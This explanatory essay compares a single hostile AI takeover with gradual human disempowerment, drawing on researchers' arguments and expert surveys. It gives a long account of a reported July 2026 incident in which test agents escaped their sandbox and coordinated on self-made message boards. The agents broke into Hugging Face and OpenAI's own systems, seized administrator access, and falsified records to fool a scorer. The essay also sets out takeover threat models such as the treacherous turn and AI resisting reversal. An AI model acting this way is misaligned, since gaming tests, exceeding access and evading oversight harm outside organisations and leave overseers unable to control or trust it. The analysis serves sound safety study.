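| It is hostile | Yes in the films; a conflicting goal is enough | Not necessary. AIs may do as they are told | Not necessary, though some people misuse AI |
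| It acts suddenly | Yes | No | Slow build-up, sudden collapse |
| It controls weapons, infrastructure, transport and production | One AI seizes them | People hand them over piece by piece | Nobody has secure control |
| Humans become redundant | Yes, after the takeover | Yes, and this causes the loss of control | Many lose their jobs, but society still needs people |

The biggest difference is in the last row. Skynet takes control first and would have to find a way to do without people later, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose control because they have already become redundant, at least as workers and soldiers.

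### From the slow route to the fast one

In November 2026 NDTV asked Stuart Russell whether loss of control would be gradual or sudden, and he said it could be either. In the gradual case, which he thinks has already begun, an office worker teaches an AI to do the job, the same happens at every level, and eventually the AI runs the organisation. Meanwhile, people do less thinking, get worse at it, and depend even more on the machines. In the sudden case, powerful machines see people as a threat and destroy them.

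Russell's slow route needs no new physics, but his examples of the fast route are hard to take seriously as forecasts. They include machines that block the sun's radiation for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air, and nobody knows how a machine could do either. He also says current AI has a very strong self-preservation instinct, which is more than the shutdown experiments show.

Gradual disempowerment could also make a sudden takeover easier. A takeover is difficult partly because crews can still switch substations by hand and officers can ignore a mistaken order. If utilities lay off those crews and armies replace those officers with automated systems, an AI with bad intentions would face far fewer obstacles. People would already have given it access to the systems it would otherwise have to break into.

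The second part of *What failure looks like* describes this transition. Some AI systems turn out to seek influence for its own sake but make themselves useful at first, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Society comes to rely on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off some failures, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. In a quieter version, generals issue an order one day and find that it isn't carried out.

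In the comments under the essay, Christiano agreed that this second part "really is more like Terminator". He also agreed with the researcher Carl Shulman that robot armies would be an important part of it, and guessed that a robot takeover might come about a year after the slow loss of influence. He thinks the important failure happens earlier, when people lose the ability to change course, and that the robots only make this failure obvious.

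None of this produces a single system, but another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested how one might emerge. Companies run by AI could merge far more easily than companies run by people, because the AIs could combine their goals and become copies of one another. Some countries would forbid such mergers, but others would allow them to get ahead, until one AI ran a whole national economy. That AI would have gained a decisive advantage through ordinary mergers, and could then turn against people. It would face the difficulties of central economic planning, and today's models have no reliable way to combine their goals. Still, this is probably the most plausible route from many systems to one, because someone would profit at each stage.

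Shulman expected the halfway stage to be short, because people would use any AI they could still trust to undo the manipulation. If they had no such AI, they would soon lose whatever control they had left. He could also imagine takeovers without a singleton, in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while the Japanese still controlled their own.

### Owners, voters and loyal machines

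*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated. Even if wages disappear, some people will still own capital that will earn a great deal, and AI can invest that income for them.

The essay acknowledges that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity. The richest tenth of American households already own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. If a few thousand families directed all the machines, most people would have as little say in the world as they would if AI ruled it.

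Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would stay in charge. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to people who built factories. The aristocrats mostly stayed rich, so this is a better precedent for losing influence than for falling into poverty.

The same thing could happen through compounding. Suppose people own half of all capital, and businesses that no person effectively controls own the other half. Both earn 25% a year, but people spend a fifth of their return, so their capital grows only 20% a year. After 20 years, they own about 31% of the total. This assumes that such businesses exist, and a legislature could forbid them.

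Voters could do that, or tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue and legal limits on what AI may own, but they expect these measures at best to delay disempowerment. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up the profits may lose out to one that doesn't. Rich countries already face this difficulty with labour and pollution laws, yet they have kept costly ones for decades while competing with countries whose laws are weaker.

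Another defence would come from AI itself. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that served their interests, it would warn them before they signed away anything important, and they could ask it which laws to support. They would then slide into irrelevance only if they ignored good advice for years.

Good advice doesn't solve every problem, however. An AI adviser might tell a fisherman that the cod are running out, but if he stays in port, other boats will catch the fish. Another might tell a company that replacing its staff is bad for society, but that refusing would bankrupt the company. But thousands of loyal AI advisers could negotiate a fishing quota and check that everyone kept to it, a process that is slow and expensive when people do it. Aligned AI would make gradual disempowerment much easier to prevent, provided that ordinary people, and not only companies and ministries, had it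 before losing their bargaining power.

### Would people put up with it?

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative catastrophe to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter, but real frogs tend to jump out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička similarly objects that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, none slows the process, and people watch passively as they lose their jobs and rights.

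Workers threatened with replacement would probably fight, as they have before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won protective rules. Jedlička adds that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Europe might protect workers while the United States leaves the matter to companies. People who depend on the AI industry for their living could also fight with radicals who want to shut it down.

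People may react before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expecting superintelligence changes politics enough to redirect AI development. There are already signs of this. Common Dreams reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and that protesters in London have marched against the risk of human extinction from AI. Even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, although a critic pointed out that he hadn't offered to slow down his own company.

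This makes a smooth slide into irrelevance look unlikely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would win. Parliament responded to the machine-breakers of 1812 by making their crime punishable by death, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters won because the studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues would say that a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, and that an AI-assisted police force could stop a revolt before it started. If both sides are right, resistance could change the outcome in the first few years but might achieve nothing twenty years later.

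### Could people take control back?

People can sometimes take back a job they have handed to machines. In 2008 the Netherlands abandoned its voting computers, after campaigners had shown how easy they were to tamper with, and went back to paper ballots. It could do this because people still knew how to count them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all the realistic ways back would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues explain this in much less detail than they describe the gradual loss of control.

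One way people could gradually lose control is by forgetting how to do the work they hand to AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skills lost to AI return orders of magnitude more slowly than they disappear. It compares this to *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome. In the model, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run because they never have to practise. The paper suggests drills in which staff work without AI. But its results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly a whole society regains lost skills. People have also relearned lost skills from books.

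Another possibility is that the AI systems wouldn't let people reverse the change. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then people would have no alternative workforce, the AIs would be collectively far stronger, and AIs that didn't want the change reversed would be doing almost everything in the world. This would certainly be irreversible, but it requires AIs that resist their owners, so the gradual loss of control would have become a takeover.

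If the AIs stay obedient, the obstacle to changing course must be other people or competition between them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments around 2049 that have delegated so much to AI that they can no longer deliberate, which leads them to delegate more. Elections and budgets continue, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. This account is speculative, and it is hard to see why a determined new government couldn't order its obedient machines to change course. It might lose a lot of growth or military strength by doing so, and perhaps no government would ever accept that. This would resemble a country's dependence on cars, which is a weaker kind of irreversibility than Christiano's.

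### Adoption and jobs so far

By the end of 2025, employment statistics had barely begun to show AI replacing human work. Companies were adopting AI quickly, but from a low base. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it has automated a department or has one employee who drafts letters with a chatbot.

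Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours and found no significant effect on either, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

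*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported a more worrying result from American payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, a figure revised to 16% that November. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. These results are compatible with the others because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain some of the fall, though the researchers tried to allow for shocks that hit individual firms.

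Such figures are a reason to doubt that mass displacement had started by then, and they are evidence against the claim that people had already lost control. They are less useful for predicting the future, because a chatbot that saves 3% of a clerk's time is very different from an agent that can do the clerk's job. A fall in labour's share of income would not necessarily be due to AI either. On the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for non-farm businesses, that share fell from about 63% to about 57% between 2000 and 2012, a decade before ChatGPT was released.

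Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to track measures such as AI's own share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. An employment survey would record no change if a bank had as many loan officers in 2030 as it does now but all of them approved whatever an AI model recommended.

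## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents gained access to a company's systems without permission, unlike in gradual disempowerment, where people give AI systems access to their institutions because they find it useful. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, the following day became known as "Skynet Day", though the writer added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

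Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after spending six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note asking for it on a service they shared. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using these messages, as well as agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that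 there was no need to stop it.

On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the shared service went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The incident responders hadn't grasped how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

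In ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software and must break in using one particular flaw. The agent proves its success by retrieving a secret string of characters. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw couldn't be used to break in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

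On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks started a new message board and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, and they got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of its infrastructure to having administrator access in several. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators had trouble using commercial AI models to study the attack, because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the investigators instead used a freely downloadable Chinese model to piece together a timeline of about 17,600 events,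 and found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

### How it ended

The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR suspects some outside process killed them, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

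Neither company knew yet whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alarm alerted staff to strange activity inside OpenAI's research systems. By then agents had gained administrator access there too. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had picked up material that the earlier agents left behind. While investigating, staff found evidence connecting the company's agents to Hugging Face. They stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

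People did regain control, but OpenAI did not discover that it was responsible until a week after the last agents had lost access to Hugging Face. The delay would have helped the agents if they had been trying to keep what they had taken.

OpenAI has since restricted internet access from its research systems and strengthened the barriers around risky tests. It is also extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every model that can use tools. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff investigated an alert in June and decided to let the test continue, so the value of the monitoring depends heavily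 on whether they now follow the 30-minute rule when it means interrupting an expensive experiment.

### What the agents were after

The agents didn't need to attack anybody to get full marks. They took four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by the wrong route. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted the answer it already had.

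Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time:

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
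| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To help the other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons and a record of an old attempt could help with either goal. Still, many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal.

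The third row of the table is the most relevant to the general argument about takeover. Two-thirds of the agents showed interest in infrastructure or passwords that might be useful later, some without a clear idea of how. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which here arose from the modest goal of passing a test.

In METR's evidence from August, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the rest of the board for permission. A third vetoed the email as manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it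 dropped the idea, although both were using computers they had no right to use. These concerns rarely made much difference. A more typical agent reasoned that the task was impossible, its peers were already attacking, and it should carry on.

### Compared with Skynet

The agents were nearly one system in the sense that a single internal model ran about 95% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. But no agent was in overall charge. One became an important organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, but others organised their own projects. The agents invented personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, a way of signing messages. These arrangements didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead because none had.

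Counting the agents by their goals is harder. Each had its own task and its own score, but many risked failing to help others learn something. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run has a 5% chance of finding a cheat that helps 500 others to pass. An agent that cares only about its own score will refuse, but one that cares about the group's total will agree, because the expected gain is 25 passes and the expected loss is 0.01. Several agents agreed to experiments like this, some after pressure from the others. One of them still had a very large budget left, but judged that its own chances were already close to zero.

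This willingness to end their own runs is nearly the opposite of what researchers looked for in the shutdown experiments. Both it and the agents' silence make the loyalty of Sable's copies look more plausible. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Companies can fix the second problem by giving agents a way to report, and they could try rewarding agents that use it.

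As for self-awareness, the agents had situational awareness. They knew that they were in a test, that their runs would end and that something would score them, although they got an important fact about the scorer wrong. Everything they did, including one agent's "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the board, can be explained without consciousness.

There is also no evidence that the agents were hostile to people. They gave some malicious files innocent-looking descriptions, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done. These records were small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying there was "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI rather than its agents.

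The break-in was fast, though it followed two months of smaller incidents. For about two days the agents controlled some of Hugging Face's computers, which is more than disabling them but far less than running the company. They controlled no weapons or power stations, and they still depended on people, since they ran on OpenAI's chips and the attack faded when most of their runs ended.

### What depends on OpenAI's word

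METR's investigation was independent in that OpenAI didn't pay for it, though OpenAI gave METR free use of its models. But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove confidential information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

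They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran about 5% of the attackers. They caught these copies making mistakes and can't rule out that some lied, so the counts in the table are approximate.

Much of the rest comes only from OpenAI, including how it trained the main model, most of what happened in May and June, and what the agents did inside its systems after 13 July. OpenAI also states that the incident didn't affect customers' data. Some descriptions have changed. On 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described the main model as "pre-release", whereas OpenAI's August report calls it a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections and argues that they are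 no cause for suspicion as long as the companies date them openly.

### Other incidents in 2026

Other companies had the same problem. Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the cases that the companies have described, an agent had a narrow task and broke rules to complete it or to appear to have completed it. None of these cases involved an attempt to take permanent control of anything.

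### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2019 about AI influence growing "with a whimper", gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent a technique companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He published the lectures with Wiblin, a podcast host, who wrote the introduction. In Wiblin's summary, the attack "followed almost the same arc an AI takeover attempt would". The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

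Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military. His definition doesn't require a single system, and Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) points out that his scenario doesn't require a machine that is conscious or hates people.

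His route begins with training that rewards high scores. A model that cares about its score, and can't get a good one honestly, has a reason to interfere with the scoring. If people would undo this when they noticed, the model also has a reason to take control of their systems, and eventually of anyone else who could intervene. In July the agents took the first of these steps, and part of the second when they got administrator access at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarised an interview Christiano gave around the same time, thinks a much more capable model could complete the remaining steps, if only to protect what it had already taken.

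Christiano's estimates are high:

- If companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, the chance of a takeover is "something like a coin flip".
- With realistic policies the chance is lower, but still "exceptionally high". He doesn't give a figure.
- Over the next year, the risk is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down.
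- The chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if nobody slows down.

Christiano says that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion", since there is no model to calculate these numbers with and no set of similar past events to count. His numbers still carry some information, because he has followed the subject for over a decade and knows a great deal about how companies train these systems. But the first and third figures can't both be checked, because they make different assumptions about what companies do.

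He also gave different time spans in the two lectures. He saw "meaningful risk" within six to 12 months in the first and material risk within six to 18 months in the second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks much of the risk comes later. His short-term worry depends on AI speeding up AI research, which METR's figures for Anthropic only partly support.

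Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned in September about swarms of AI agents. The July attack shows why the number of agents matters. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because when one agent crashes, the agents watching it can report what happened.

### Reasons for doubt

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The company had also switched off the safeguards its products normally have. In a test it created afterwards, its models' tendency to break into systems they shouldn't touch fell more than a hundredfold when the company restored the standard ChatGPT instructions and software.

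The factors behind the attack aren't unusual individually, although their combination was. OpenAI admits it can't ensure that every training task is solvable as intended, and its own review found that training had rewarded some agents for exploiting their surroundings. This behaviour became more common as the main model's training went on. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring with so many agents, because it would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

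Other people see the attack as an ordinary security failure with an unusual culprit. The programmer Simon Willison files it under "accidental cyberattacks" on his blog. He also quotes an executive at Modal, which rents out computing power, who said a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and the agents had used it (Willison, 2026). A human intruder could have done the same. This view fairly describes part of what happened, and better security would have prevented much of it. However, the agents also found previously unknown flaws, which even careful companies have.

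The most important disagreement is about whether such incidents could escalate. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes Christiano as telling reporters in October that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms". He said the danger lay in scaling them up to much more powerful systems. Zvi suspects that many people don't believe an incident like this could escalate, and he lists reasons it might not. An AI might get its reward and stop, much as LeCun argued that a robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. It might decide that the consequences or the risk of getting caught weren't worth it. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage.

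The July attack doesn't show whether the first of these possibilities is right, because many of the agents never submitted an answer. Their runs ended while they were still trying to cheat, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped once they had a passing score. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving agents a passing score partway through a simulated break-in and seeing whether they stop.

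Sceptics sometimes say that a real takeover would require something close to magic, a word Scott Alexander objects to in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He remembers people saying that AI would be dangerous only if somebody could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. His example is a good reason not to dismiss a step just because it sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't show that the remaining steps are as easy as raising money. An AI that had taken over its own test would still need a way to keep running after somebody at the data centre turned off the power.

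## How experts rate a single-system takeover against other AI catastrophes

Most surveys ask researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is, but not how it would happen. A researcher who answers 10% might be imagining Skynet, a war between countries or a slow loss of influence. The best exception is a survey from August 2020, when Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance. Of these, 75 (56%) answered, and the results came out in 2021.

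The survey asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause.

| Scenario | What happens | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10% |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Several AIs learn in training to seek influence, then turn on people once they are capable enough | 12% |
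| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | 12.5% |
| War | People fight a catastrophic war that wouldn't have happened without AI | 10% |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | 10% |
| Other | Anything else | 20% |

The scenario in the first row is the closest any expert poll has come to the Terminator scenario. It involves a single hostile, fast system, though the system needn't be self-aware. The next two rows correspond to the two halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in reverse order.

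No scenario dominated, but individual researchers often had strong opinions. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 20%. The researchers weren't very confident, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Why the medians don't add up

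The six rows cover every possibility, but their medians total only 74.5%. Medians need not total 100%, even when each person's answers do. For example, if three researchers each gave 90% to a different one of three scenarios and 5% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario would be 5%, and the medians would total 15%.

In the survey, the medians for the first three scenarios, in which AI systems themselves take or gain control, add up to 34.5%. When Carlier and his colleagues instead added up each person's own answers for those three scenarios, the median total was 50%.

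Unlike the medians, the averages would have to total 100% if everyone had filled in every row with answers that added up to 100%. The six averages total about 107%, so some people probably didn't. The single hostile AI scenario averaged 16%, well above its median, because a few people gave it very high figures.

All these figures also assume a catastrophe has happened. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that a single hostile AI would be the cause if one happened, gives that scenario a 2% chance overall. Somebody who thinks AI catastrophes are nearly impossible could also give the 10% figure.

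The survey is a historical record, taken more than two years before ChatGPT's release and before anyone had seen AI agents break into a company. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI, perhaps because other scenarios had come to seem more likely. The respondents were people who had chosen to work on AI risk. A few of the "other" scenarios they described were variations on the first three, so the 10% may be slightly too low.

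### Newer comparisons

No later survey seems to have asked researchers to choose between one system and many. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest, with a study of 272 experts in late 2025. It ran for three rounds, and between rounds the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. Five of the results were:

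| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The order of the rows means little. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for concentration of power.

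These estimates cover any catastrophe, not just a takeover. The study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold, so a catastrophe in this sense can leave people in control. A takeover could also come under several headings, because "dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misaligned goals and accidents. Still, the experts were clearly worried about more than rogue AI. When they picked their three biggest concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%.

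People who specialise in extreme risks have also become more interested in the danger of people using AI to seize power. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk answered questions about where their community should put its effort. Of these, 43 wanted more work on that danger, while opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. Their answers may reflect how neglected they thought each problem was, and a critic complained that the organisers had recommended essays arguing for more work on AI-enabled seizures of power.

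An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews had similar results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most respondents thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

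### The big surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series of surveys that Katja Grace's research project has run since 2016. It came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project wrote to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate), and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

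On the main question, respondents put the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. In the 2023 edition, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The mean barely moved in a year, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People like round numbers, so many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, with few in between. The median can then jump from one cluster to the next when a small share of people change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there.

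Researchers also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and that non-experts have no consensus to defer to.

Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, and the researchers who replied may have been more worried or less busy than those who didn't. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the project looked for names. Selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly.

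The criticism most relevant to the Terminator scenario comes from Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in an earlier edition and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern. Both are right, because a survey can show that many researchers are worried without showing what worries them. Their estimates don't distinguish a fear of AI-designed viruses from a fear of Skynet.

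### What people mean by p(doom)

Researchers often call an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The estimates it collects include 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Hinton says any such number is a wild guess.

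Wording affects answers even within one survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment. It asked others how likely a human *inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. These answers are inconsistent as a set of beliefs, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause that outcome. But the second question supplies a cause, and the extra detail may make the outcome seem more likely, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers are sensitive to framing, which is why it keeps asking its questions in several ways.

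Estimates also depend on the outcome being forecast. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, summarised in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were therefore about six times higher for catastrophe and eight times higher for extinction. Comparing the experts' figure for catastrophe with the superforecasters' figure for extinction would make the gap look more than 30-fold.

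Two people can agree about the risks and still report different values of p(doom) because they define doom differently. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped to investigate the July attack, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Suppose two people accept this guess and put the chance of a takeover at 20%. If one counts any takeover as doom and the other counts only extinction, the first will give a p(doom) of 20% and the second 5%. Christiano's "coin flip" is an estimate of takeover, so it uses the broader definition.

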